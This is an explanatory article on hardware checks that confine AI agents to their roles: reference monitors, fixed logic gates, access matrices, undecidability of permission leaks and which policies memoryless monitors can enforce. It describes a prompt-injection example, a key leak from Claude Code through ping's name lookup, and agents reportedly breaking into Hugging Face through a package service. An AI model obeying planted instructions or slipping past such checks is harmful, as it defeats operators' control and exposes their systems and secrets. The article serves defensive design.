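# Hardware checks that keep an AI system within its authorisation and role

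## What it means to enforce a role in hardware

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that turn its outputs into actions, such as writing a file, sending a network request or commanding a motor. People who deploy agents give them permissions and normally rely on software to enforce them. That software can be misconfigured or attacked, and it often runs on the same machine as the agent. Hardware enforcement moves part of the enforcement to a physical device on the path between the agent and the things it acts on. In the simplest version, the device is a fixed logic circuit that outputs either "pass" or "block" for each action. It has no program or stored values that anyone can rewrite.

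### One write and four places to stop it

Suppose a company gives an agent the role "reader" and asks it to summarise a folder of maintenance reports. An attacker has planted a sentence in one report telling whoever reads it to change the pump settings file. The agent treats the sentence as an instruction and tries to write to the file. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

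The model itself could stop the attempt. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and the training helps. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues against relying on this training, because persistent attackers keep finding ways past such defences and a model's behaviour can vary between runs. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program a user starts.

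If the model obeys the planted sentence, the next check is the agent software, which turns the model's text into tool calls and can hold a list of the calls a reader may make. Such lists have gaps. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let the network utility "ping" run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and leak them inside the name lookup that ping performs.

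The operating system runs below the agent software and can check file operations from any program. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a read-only mode that works this way on a user's machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, one line in a configuration file sets the mode, and the operating system's sandboxing enforces it. A different setting removes the sandbox. Administrators can limit which modes are available. In a configuration that OpenAI has published, a second file restricts Codex to read-only mode and a mode that allows it to write to the working folder. Even in the second mode, Codex keeps the folder's configuration directory read-only.

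The last chance to stop the write is on the cable that carries it from the computer to the disk. Forensic investigators already use a hardware write blocker there to copy a seized disk without altering it. NIST's *Hardware Write Blocker Device (HWB) Specification Version 1.0* (2003), a draft from the US standards institute, requires the device to block every command that modifies the disk and pass every command that only reads or gathers information. It also allows the device to report a blocked command as successful, in which case the agent would get confirmation of a write that never happened.

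Write blockers show that a check can work on the wire. They are weaker evidence that such a check withstands an adversary, because NIST's draft assumed a non-hostile environment and NIST's comments on a revision (2004) put misuse of the storage device outside the scope. A device on the wire is also not necessarily fixed logic. NIST (2012) attributed the blocking to "firmware logic", and firmware is commonly a stored program, though it can also be plain circuitry.

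Moving the check downwards makes it coarser, because an operating system works with files while a disk works with numbered sectors. A simple blocker can therefore make the agent a reader of a whole disk, but it cannot easily make the agent a reader of one file and a writer of the next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for this kind of mismatch between the terms of a policy and the terms available where a system enforces it.

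### Authorisation, role and policy

All four checks need a statement of who may do what. The standard form is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described as general enough to cover almost all the schemes then in use. Rows are subjects (Lampson's word was "domains"), columns are resources, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the resource. For the company with the pump it might look like this:

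| | Maintenance reports | Pump settings file | Pump motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | read | read | |
| Agent B | read, write | read | start, stop |
| Site engineer | read, write | read, write | start, stop |

An agent's authorisation is its row in the table, which lists every action it may take and the resources it may take them on. The policy is the rule that determines the table's entries. When Agent A tries to write to the settings file, the check looks up the cell for that agent and file, finds only "read", and blocks the write.

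A table like this grows quickly. With 200 agents and 50 resources, it has 10,000 cells, and someone has to set each one correctly. Role-based access control splits it into two tables. One lists the rights of each role, which is a named bundle of permissions for a kind of task, and the other records which subject holds which role. With five roles, there are 250 cells and 200 assignments to maintain. This matches how organisations already divide work. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of an airline where booking clerks may make and cancel reservations, while boarding staff may also print the passenger list for their own flights.

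Roles suit hardware because a circuit does not have to distinguish 200 agents. Three wires can carry a code for any of five roles, but the code must be correct and the agent must not be able to set it. Lampson dealt with the same problem in software by having the system attach the sender's identity to every message. If process 6389 sends 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot change the first number.

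Permissions also change, which makes them much harder to analyse. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a user called O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. To answer this, one must check O'Hara's cell in the matrix, then whether O'Hara may edit that cell, then whether O'Hara may edit the rule about who edits it, and so on. If the rules for changing the matrix are general enough, no algorithm can answer such questions in every case. A matrix that nobody can change avoids this regress, but its permissions can never be updated.

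### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that cannot be bypassed dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reports an expert panel's conclusions to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locks keep outsiders from a machine, but the panel was concerned with malicious users who already have legitimate access and can run programs of their own choosing. An AI agent with a command line is in a similar position.

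Anderson's central concept was the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind that program may do. The report set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked, with no exceptions for privileged programs.
3. It must be small enough that analysis and testing can cover it completely.

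Anderson then applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a register that, like a reference monitor, confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But user programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check switched off, so the machine failed the second requirement. If the operating system was itself the monitor, it failed the third requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. On tampering, Anderson pointed to the number of successful break-ins.

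The mechanism's size matters because a failed attack is little evidence that a system is secure. The Air Force already used "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break into systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. But if a team had found nothing, Anderson wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), the only safe conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown. Confidence has to come from covering every case, so Anderson asked for a mechanism small enough to test "exhaustively if necessary".

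Complete mediation means that no action can reach its target without passing the check. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. They also distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Even a well-designed check does not guarantee complete mediation. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a preprint from a Chinese security company, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an "execution boundary" as the last point at which a system can still deny an action before it has an outside effect, and they concede that whether every path crosses the boundary depends on the deployment. In the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, restricting direct network connections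 was not enough, because a shared service for fetching software packages could make requests on the agents' behalf.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the read-only mode in Codex, it includes the operating system, the sandbox and the configuration file. A hardware gate is attractive because it makes this base smaller, but the base always includes the wiring around the gate and the source of the role code as well as the gate itself.

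A check is fail-closed if it blocks the action whenever the check itself fails, loses power or receives an invalid input. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a practical reason for a closely related rule, that access should require explicit permission. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission will probably block something legitimate, and a user will soon complain, whereas a bug in a mechanism that lists prohibitions will probably let something through, and nobody may notice. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can approve Codex's riskier actions, is fail-closed, so an action does not run if its review hits an error or times out. Industrial interlocks that cut a machine's power when a guard opens apply the same principle in hardware.

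### Circuits with and without memory

A circuit with no program and no memory looks like the extreme case of Anderson's third requirement. Engineers call it combinational: its output depends only on its present inputs. The disk commands in NIST's draft make a convenient example. The code for reading sectors is 20 in hexadecimal, or 00100000 in binary, and the code for writing sectors is 30, or 00110000. They differ in one bit. Assume, ignoring the timing rules of a real disk cable, that the eight bits arrive together on wires c7 down to c0. A gate that passes the read command and nothing else computes

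allow = (not c7) and (not c6) and c5 and (not c4) and (not c3) and (not c2) and (not c1) and (not c0).

Seven inverters and an eight-input AND gate are enough to build this gate. A technician can try all 256 possible inputs and confirm that exactly one gives "allow". (A usable gate would need to permit a few more codes, such as the one that identifies the disk.) Allowing only permitted codes is safer than blocking forbidden ones, because a gate that blocked only code 30 would pass the other 255, including C5 and CA, which are also write commands. The code alone doesn't always show whether a command reads or writes. NIST's table lists B0 for several operations, some that read data and some that write it, so a gate with only these eight input wires must pass all of them or none.

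The output of a sequential circuit depends on stored values as well as present inputs. An engineer could add a flip-flop, which stores one bit, to the disk gate and have the gate pass code 30 whenever that bit is 1. A pulse on a "set" wire turns the bit to 1, and a pulse on a "reset" wire turns it back to 0. The gate then passes or blocks the same write command depending on what happened earlier. This lets an engineer unlock the disk for an hour, but it also makes the disk's safety depend on who can reach the "set" wire.

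Computer designers faced this problem long ago. Saltzer and Schroeder described a hardware check between processor and memory that compares each address with two stored numbers marking out the region a program may use. This simple check would protect nothing if any program could load new numbers. The machine therefore needs a second mechanism that allows loading only while a "privileged" bit is on, and a third that controls what can turn that bit on. The supervisor program, the core of the operating system, is part of all three.

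Removing the program and the memory from the check rules out two kinds of attack. The first is code injection. A processor executes numbers from memory as instructions, so an attacker who can put chosen numbers in the right place can make the processor do something new. Modern processors can mark memory as writable or executable but never both, which blocks the simplest attacks, although attackers have learned to string together instructions already in memory. A combinational circuit fetches no instructions, so an attacker who controls its inputs can only choose among the answers fixed by the wiring.

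The second is corruption of stored permissions. When a permission is stored in a file, table or register, an attack or an administrator's mistake can change it, and the change lasts. In a combinational gate, the policy is the pattern of connections, so a passing electrical fault may produce one wrong output but doesn't affect later ones. A mistake in the wiring, however, is permanent.

A combinational circuit, which has no memory, is also easier to test, within limits. With n input wires, it has 2ⁿ cases. Adding k stored bits can multiply that number by up to 2ᵏ, and testers must also get the circuit into each state. Even without memory, 64 input wires give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases, which would take more than half a million years to test at a million per second. For wide inputs, engineers therefore have to use mathematical proof instead of testing every case.

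### Three questions for any such check

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", can lead to false confidence in the whole system. A fixed circuit invites exactly that kind of confidence. Anyone considering one as a safeguard for an AI agent should therefore ask:

1. What can the check enforce, given the signals that reach it and its lack of memory?
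2. What must people assume about everything around it? Anderson's model, for instance, took for granted that the hardware worked, that the system had correctly identified every user, and that someone was protecting the machine and its communication lines.
3. What does the check leave open about the model's behaviour? OpenAI tells Codex users that they are trusting enforced limits and not just the agent's intentions. If the reader in the example tries to write a thousand times and fails each time, the settings file is intact. What has the company learned about the agent?

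## A role check built from logic gates

The disk gate in the previous section takes one command code as input. A role check also needs the role and the resource. For the company with the pump, eight wires are enough: r1 and r0 carry the role, p2 to p0 the operation, and s2 to s0 the resource. One output wire, "allow", controls a switch on the path to the equipment. We assume that the eight bits arrive together and that an upstream component has already translated the agent's text into these codes, which is itself a hard problem.

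The role codes are 01 for reader, 10 for operator and 11 for engineer. The operation codes are 001 for read, 010 for write, 011 for start and 100 for stop. The resource codes are 001 for the maintenance reports, 010 for the pump settings file and 011 for the pump motor. Every other code is invalid. The policy is the company's access matrix from the previous section, with Agent A as the reader, Agent B as the operator and the site engineer as the engineer. The policy permits 13 of the 256 combinations of role, operation and resource codes.

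The expression for the reader is

reader_ok = (not r1) and r0 and (not p2) and (not p1) and p0 and (not s2) and (s1 xor s0).

Here "xor" means that exactly one of the two bits is 1, so the resource must be 001 or 010. The operator and the engineer have longer expressions of the same kind, and an OR gate joins the three into "allow". These are some of the 256 rows:

| Role | Operation | Resource | Allow | Meaning |
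|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 001 | 001 | 1 | reader reads reports |
| 01 | 010 | 010 | 0 | reader writes to settings file |
| 10 | 011 | 011 | 1 | operator starts motor |
| 10 | 010 | 010 | 0 | operator writes to settings file |
| 11 | 010 | 010 | 1 | engineer writes to settings file |
| 11 | 011 | 001 | 0 | engineer "starts" a report |
| 01 | 111 | 001 | 0 | invalid operation code |
| 00 | 001 | 001 | 0 | invalid role code |

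The write that the planted sentence caused is encoded as 01 010 010, and the gate blocks it. Invalid codes need no special handling because they match none of the three expressions, so the output is 0. A cable fault that pulls all eight wires to 0 or all eight to 1 also gives an output of 0, because 00 000 000 and 11 111 111 both contain invalid codes.

### Stating and proving the guarantee

Let P be the set of the 13 permitted triples. The guarantee is:

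for every role r, operation p and resource s, if allow(r, p, s) = 1, then (r, p, s) is in P.

A gate whose output is stuck at 0 satisfies this guarantee, so a working pump also requires checking the converse, that every triple in P gives 1. A gate that fails this second check blocks legitimate work, whereas violating the guarantee lets a forbidden action through.

Since the circuit has no memory, it can be proved correct by testing every possible input. A test program sets the inputs to each value from 00000000 to 11111111 and checks that the output is 1 exactly when the triple is in P. The output should be 1 for 13 inputs and 0 for the other 243, of which 23 combine valid codes in a way that the policy forbids and 220 contain at least one invalid code. P has to come from the policy document, because if the tester derives it from the circuit's own expressions, the test will miss any mistake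 in them.

Running this test on a simulation verifies the design, and running it on the finished chip also catches manufacturing faults. McCluskey (1987), in *Exhaustive and Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing*, considered such a test economically practical for some circuits. However, some broken transistors leave a wire connected to neither the supply nor ground, and the wire then keeps its previous value for a while. A test that tries each row once can miss this fault if the wire happens to hold the right value from the row before. Engineers look for such faults with pairs of inputs, and testing all 65,536 ordered pairs of rows would take about 66 microseconds at a billion tests a second.

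### When there are too many rows

Real systems have more than seven resources, so they need more input wires and the test takes longer:

| Input bits | Rows | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.26 microseconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |

A gate that checks a 32-bit memory address, four bits of role and four bits of operation has 40 inputs, so an engineer with enough time can test every row of its truth table. With a 64-bit address the gate has 72 inputs, and testing every row is no longer feasible.

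Engineers then use equivalence checking, which proves that a circuit matches a reference circuit without checking each row. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*. Both circuits receive the same inputs, an XOR gate compares each pair of matching outputs, and an OR gate combines the results. This combined circuit, called a miter, outputs 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that makes the miter output 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. Suppose a designer drops "not p2" from the reader's expression to save a gate. The invalid operation 101 would then pass as a read, and the solver would return a counterexample such as 01 101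 001.

Solvers save time by deducing what follows from each assumption. If the reader's expression is 1, then all seven terms in it must be 1, so p1 must be 0. That rules out the 128 rows in which p1 is 1. XOR gates allow far fewer deductions. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a chain of XOR gates, a solver typically has to fix almost all the inputs before it can deduce anything about the rest.

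Difficulty therefore depends more on a circuit's structure than on its width. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of sub-circuits inside one industrial arithmetic circuit. A solver matched a pair with 96 inputs in under 0.01 seconds but did not finish within an hour on ten pairs with only 28 to 32 inputs. Another method, which computes exact output probabilities, solved each of those ten in under two and a half minutes. But its memory use grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and it timed out on every listed pair with 36 or more.

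Multipliers are among the hardest circuits to check. A 32-by-32-bit multiplier has 64 input bits, far too many for a row-by-row test. Zhu and colleagues restructured the miters before passing them to a solver, which handled all 20 of their test circuits built from these multipliers within 2,000 seconds. A permission check consists mostly of AND gates, OR gates and comparisons with fixed codes, so it should be much easier to verify.

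The solver's answer still needs checking. Anyone can test a counterexample by running it through the circuit, but an answer of "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, can't be tested this way. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found four solvers that sometimes gave this answer wrongly, though they were mostly built for richer logics than a miter needs. The remedy is to have the solver write out its proof, called a certificate. Philipp's example uses four conditions: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If x is 0, the first condition forces y to be 1, and the second then fails. If x is 1, the third condition forces y to be 1, and the fourth then fails. No values of x and y therefore satisfy all four. The certificate lists these steps and the conditions each one uses, so a small program can check them without doing any searching.

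Philipp also found defects in three programs of this kind, and had AI agents build new ones with machine-checked proofs of correctness. A test during that work exposed a gap that a gate could easily have too. The proof of one checker covered its decision but not the step that announced it. A version with the two announcements swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected something. In the pump example, an inverted wire between "allow" and the switch would cause the same failure.

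This kind of proof cannot catch a mistake in P. If someone lists "reader, write, settings file" as permitted, a circuit that lets readers change the pump settings will pass both the 256-row test and the solver's check.

### What "preserved" adds

The company wants its agent to stay a reader for as long as it runs. A circuit without memory computes the same function at every moment t, so

if allow(t) = 1, then (r(t), p(t), s(t)) is in P.

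An agent cannot wear the gate down by repeating a request, and no series of harmless requests will loosen it. But this statement holds for whichever role code is on the wires at time t. It doesn't imply that this is the role the company assigned. For the role to persist, a second condition must hold:

r(t) = 01 for every t.

An electrician can make this true by soldering r1 to ground and r0 to the supply voltage. This fixes two of the eight inputs, leaving 64 rows in the truth table. The output is 1 only in the rows for reading the reports and reading the settings file, so the gate blocks everything else, whatever the agent outputs and however long it runs.

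Fuses serve the same purpose on a chip whose role isn't known until after it is made. Someone burns the role code into the chip once, and the circuit reads it from then on. This works only if the agent can't reach the circuit that burns the fuses. The codes in the example are also a poor choice for fuses. If burning a fuse changes a 0 to a 1, one more burn turns the reader's 01 into the engineer's 11. A single faulty wire could do the same. A third role wire solves both problems. With the codes 011, 101 and 110, changing any one bit produces an invalid code, and burning another fuse can only produce 111, which is also invalid. The extra wire increases the test to 512 rows.

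Now suppose that the role bits come from a register, a small store that some other part of the system can write to:

1. The register holds 01. The agent tries to write to the settings file, and the gate blocks 01 010 010.
2. Something writes 11 into the register.
3. The agent tries again. The gate receives 11 010 010, which is in P, and lets it through.
4. Something writes 01 back into the register.

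The gate has worked correctly throughout, but a reader has still changed the pump settings, and the register looks the same as it did at the start.

Designers can protect the register with a lock bit. The register accepts a new role only while the lock is 0, and the lock can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Although this circuit has memory, engineers can still prove that the role stays fixed. They show that "the lock is 1 and the role is 01" is true when start-up ends, and that if it is true at one clock tick, it is true at the next. Such a statement is called an inductive invariant. Proofs that two circuits with memory are equivalent can also take this form, and *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) reports that an independent program could check all of its proofs in an acceptable amount of time and memory. But the lock has to open again when the machine restarts, so the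 guarantee depends on who can force a restart and what sets the role during start-up.

For a larger system, the property to prove is a form of non-interference: no change in the agent's inputs can ever change the role register. The standard approach is to put two copies of a design side by side, let only the inputs in question differ, and prove that the outputs or data in question always match (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026, *SecIC3*). The proof must cover every state the design can reach, which is much harder than covering every input. On a set of ten designs, Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues' method found proofs up to 49.3 times as fast as existing tools. They also say that current work in formal security verification handles only small hardware systems and does not scale to real-world designs.

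### The theorem about changing permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could ever get access to a file became the subject of a theorem a year later. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a protection system as an access matrix and a finite set of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of simple operations, which can enter or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or object. One of their examples lets the owner of a file share it:

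if "own" is in the cell (owner, file), enter "read" into the cell (friend, file).

A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that did not already contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system and starting matrix, whether some sequence of commands can leak a particular right.

Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of computation. The machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads a symbol, replaces it and moves one square left or right, depending on the machine's current state. Each subject in the matrix represents one square of the tape. The subject has a right to itself named after the symbol on that square, and it "owns" the subject that represents the next square, which keeps the squares in order. The subject under the head also has a right named after the machine's state.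 Each move becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the head reaches unused tape, a command creates another subject. The right named after the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

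The answer changes when the commands are weaker:

| What the commands may do | Can an algorithm decide whether a right leaks? |
|---|---|
| Anything in the model | No |
| One simple operation per command | Yes, but the general problem is NP-complete |
| Anything except create subjects or objects | Yes, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing, because the matrix is fixed | Yes, by looking up a cell |

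Every known method for solving NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. The company's table has nine cells with four possible rights in each, so it has 36 yes-or-no entries. That allows about 69 billion possible tables, which a computer could search. With 200 agents and 50 resources, the table would have 40,000 entries, and no computer could search every possible table.

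In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found errors in the 1976 paper. For example, the proof for one-operation commands ignored deletions, even though a subject can lose a right and then regain it, which counts as a leak under the 1976 paper's definition. They repaired the proof, and the main undecidability result stands.

A fixed gate corresponds to a system with no commands, so its matrix can never change. Checking whether row 01 010 010 gives 1 therefore settles whether the reader could ever gain write access to the settings file. This is the strongest theoretical argument for permissions that nobody can change, because it replaces a question about every possible future, which may have no general method of solution, with a lookup. Other arguments for fixed circuits, such as having fewer parts to attack, are matters of degree.

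The theorem only rules out a single method that works for all systems, and Harrison and colleagues stressed that designers can still prove individual systems safe. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in the same year whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. The theorem is also no reason to prefer hardware. Harrison and colleagues called it "immaterial" whether hardware or software carries out the operations, and a fixed table in software is just as easy to look up. Hardware can, however, provide better evidence that the table is fixed.

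Safety is decidable for a two-bit role register because the register has only four possible values, and an engineer can list every permitted change between them. It becomes undecidable when a general-purpose program, such as an operating system, decides when to make those changes.

### Where the state goes

Suppose the motor stops one night and the company wants its reader to restart it. If the role wires are soldered, someone has to open the cabinet to change them. A key switch on the front, with one position for 01 and another for 10, would be quicker. But the designers set out to avoid stored values that can change while the system runs, and the switch's position is one. The switch would therefore give the installation memory, even though the gate still has none.

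Delegation raises the same problem. Suppose an operator agent starts a helper that should only read reports. If both send their requests through a gate with its role wires fixed at 10, the helper has all the operator's rights. The company can give the helper its own cable and gate, or it can add a component that sets the role code for each request. That component has to identify which agent sent the request. *AKER* (Restuccia, Meza and Kastner, 2021) shows how this can go wrong inside a chip. AXI, a widely used standard for communication between a chip's components, doesn't identify the component that issued a request. Designers often use AXI's ID signals to do this, although the signals are meant to separate parallel tasks. One component may use several IDs, and the standard doesn't prevent an ID from changing along the way.

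To cut off a hard-wired reader, the company needs someone on site to disconnect it. With a role register, an administrator could block everything remotely by writing 00, but an attacker who gained control of the register could also write 11. To let software revoke a role at any time but never grant one, a designer can add a stored bit that software can set but only a physical key can clear, and have the gate block everything while the bit is set. An attacker who controlled the software could then stop the work but gain no new permissions.

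Restuccia and colleagues rejected hard-wired permissions for chips because a chip goes through testing and several manufacturers before it reaches its user, and it needs different permissions during start-up, reset and normal operation. Their design places a checking module beside each untrusted component and stores the permitted address ranges in registers. The module blocks every request until a trusted component has loaded those ranges. After one illegal request, it blocks everything from the offending component until the trusted component readmits it. They verified the design against a list of known hardware weaknesses, including when OpenTitan, a separate security component, configures the modules. But they assumed that the trusted component works correctly.

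The pump gate needs a similar assumption once its role can change. Its proof covers whatever role is set on the wires, but whether that role is correct depends on whoever sets them. If an attacker takes over the setter, the agent can act as an engineer even though the proof still holds.

Fixed logic limits the damage in that case, because the setter can only choose among roles built into the gate. An attacker who controls only the role wires can get at most the engineer's six combinations of operation and resource, while one who could rewrite the whole policy could permit any of the 64. The company could reduce the damage further by leaving the engineer's expression out of the agents' gate and giving the site engineer a separate connection. Then no setting of the role wires would let an agent write to the settings file through that gate.

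## What a check without memory cannot enforce

The pump gate always produces the same output for the same eight bits. Some policies need more than this, because whether an action is harmful can depend on when it happens in a run. A $2,000 payment that is fine in the morning may break a daily limit in the afternoon.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. He included reference monitors, firewalls and most hardware protection. Such a monitor has no information about the program's future steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

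1. Each run is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, whatever other runs are possible.
2. If the beginning of a run is unacceptable, no continuation can make it acceptable.
3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is called a safety property, a technical term for a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens. Ordinary access control is one, since the bad thing is a forbidden operation. Basin (2012) notes that access rules based on a program's history are too.

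Some common aims do not meet these conditions. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then writes "yes" in a public log. This leaks information only if the agent would have written "no" had the salaries been different, and the run itself doesn't show whether it would have. "The operator can eventually stop the motor" fails the third condition because the next attempt might succeed, however long the operator has waited. Adding a five-second deadline turns this into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because it can halt a program but can't stop time from passing. More memory would not help in any of these cases. Later researchers proved that monitors can enforce some policies beyond safety properties if they can insert their own actions and suppress the program's. A gate that only passes or blocks commands can't insert a stop command when nobody has issued one.

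Schneider described these monitors as automata. An automaton has a set of states and a rule that gives, for each state and action, the states it can move to. The monitor lets an action through if the automaton can move, and stops the program if it can't. The monitor's only record of the past is the automaton's current state.

### A monitor with one state

A combinational gate corresponds to an automaton with a single state. For each action, the automaton either returns to that state or has nowhere to go. Let A be the set of actions for which it returns. A run then passes under this condition:

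the gate passes all of a₁, a₂, …, aₙ if and only if every one of them is in A.

Conversely, for any set A of input codes, an engineer can wire a gate that passes exactly those codes. A memoryless check can therefore enforce exactly the policies under which a run is acceptable whenever each of its actions is acceptable on its own.

No memoryless check can exactly enforce a policy if the actions from two acceptable runs can be combined, in some order, into an unacceptable run. A gate that passes both runs must also pass the combination. Adding more memoryless gates in series doesn't help, because together they act as a single gate that passes only the actions they all allow. A memoryless gate also can't keep an agent shut off after its first violation, since that requires a stored bit.

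A memoryless gate can enforce a stricter policy in place of one that requires memory. Schneider pointed out that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but it may block legitimate runs, and in the extreme case it blocks every run.

### Three small payments

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $5,000 a day, and the agent makes three payments of $2,000 in one day. The first two are within the limit, but the third brings the total to $6,000. A gate without memory receives the same amount each time, so it must either approve all three payments or block all three.

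A lower limit on each payment only slows the agent down. With a limit of $1, the agent breaks the $5,000 cap at the 5,001st payment. Unless something else restricts the number of payments, a memoryless gate can guarantee the cap only by blocking every payment.

The repair is a counter, which stores the amount spent so far:

allow = 1 if spent + amount ≤ 5,000;
after each allowed payment, spent becomes spent + amount.

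In whole dollars, the counter has 5,001 possible values, so it needs 13 bits. A smaller store would fail on some sequences of payments, because any two totals leave different amounts to spend, so some payment is allowed after one total but not after the other.

The counter can fail in ways that the gate could not. If the adder also has only 13 bits, it wraps round to 0 at 8,192, so an agent that has spent $4,000 could request $4,192, and the gate would compute a total of 0 and pass the payment. An attacker could also exploit the daily reset. One who can trigger it after every second payment can spend $4,000 each time. So can one who controls the clock, or who can cut the power to a counter that restarts at 0. A fail-closed counter would restart at 5,000, so the agent could spend nothing until an authorised person reset it.

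Timing causes a subtler failure. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from Amazon's cloud division in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still $0 at each check, so all three pass. If it adds up requests, the rule blocks the third. But then a payment that fails at the bank can still use up part of the budget, so an attacker who can make payments fail can block legitimate ones.

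### Sending after reading a secret file

A policy might let an agent send status reports and read a secret file, but forbid it to send anything after reading the file. Schneider used almost the same policy to illustrate his automata. Each action is acceptable on its own, so a memoryless gate must either allow the forbidden sequence or block one of the two actions altogether.

One stored bit, here called "seen", is enough. It starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads the file:

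allow = not (seen and send);
after each allowed action, seen becomes (seen or read_secret).

| Action | "seen" before the action | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| Send status report | 0 | 1 |
| Read secret file | 0 | 1 |
| Send status report | 1 | 0 |

The circuit has no wire that clears this bit, so once the agent has read the file, it can never send another report. For enforcement, Schneider required that the monitored program be unable to interfere with the monitor's state, so if the company adds a reset, the agent must not be able to trigger it. Even an authorised reset may be unsafe, because it clears the bit but not the agent's working memory or saved notes, which may still contain the secret.

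An attacker could also use the bit to silence the agent. If a planted instruction got the agent to open the secret file, the check would block every later message, including a warning to the operator.

The check's inputs need as much care as the bit. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to cover them all. The name lookup that leaked keys from Claude Code is an example of an obscure way to send a message.

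### Proposing and approving

Separation of duty means that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. For example, a rule might forbid the same agent from both proposing and approving a payment.

In the static version, no role includes the rights to both propose and approve, and no agent can hold two roles. A memoryless gate can enforce this. An engineer checks the truth table to confirm that no role code gives 1 for both rights. Each agent's role must also stay fixed, because an agent that could switch roles could propose under one and approve under the other. This makes the system less flexible, since the proposers can't take over if the only approver breaks down.

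The dynamic version lets an agent hold the rights to propose and approve payments, but not use both on the same payment. Agent A may propose payment 17 and approve payment 18, which Agent B proposed, but A may not approve payment 17. Whether the gate should allow the request "A approves 17" depends on who proposed that payment, so the gate needs a record of each payment's proposer. For 200 agents and 50 open payments, storing one flag for each agent and payment would take 10,000 bits. Since each payment has only one proposer, the gate can instead store an 8-bit agent number for each payment, which takes 400 bits.

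If Agent A can get that record erased while payment 17 is still open, it can approve its own proposal. A might also start a helper agent with its own number and have the helper approve the payment. An attacker might resubmit an old approval, a replay problem that chip licences also face.

The Chinese Wall policy, which comes from financial consulting, also depends on history. Suppose an agency's clients are two banks and two oil companies. A new agent may read any client's files. Once it has read one bank's files, it may no longer read the other bank's, but it may still read either oil company's. Four flags for each agent, one per client, are enough to enforce this rule on reading. Without them, the agency has to assign each agent to one bank and one oil company in advance.

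Clearing an agent's flags, or giving it a new identity with blank flags, lets it read both banks' files. An attacker can also misuse flags that work correctly by getting the agent to open one file from the wrong bank, which locks it out of the bank it was supposed to work for.

### Putting the history on an input wire

A gate can stay combinational if another component supplies the history. For payments, each request could carry the proposer's number, and the gate would only have to check that this number differs from the approver's. The component that fills in the proposer's number would then have to remember it, and would become part of the trusted computing base.

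Dogwood, the AWS policy language behind the three-transfer example, works this way in software. It extends Cedar, an older AWS language whose rules evaluate each request on its own. InfoQ explains that Dogwood's interpreter searches the record of past tool calls and adds the result to the request as an extra field before Cedar decides whether to allow it. A sample rule from AWS permits an agent to sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour.

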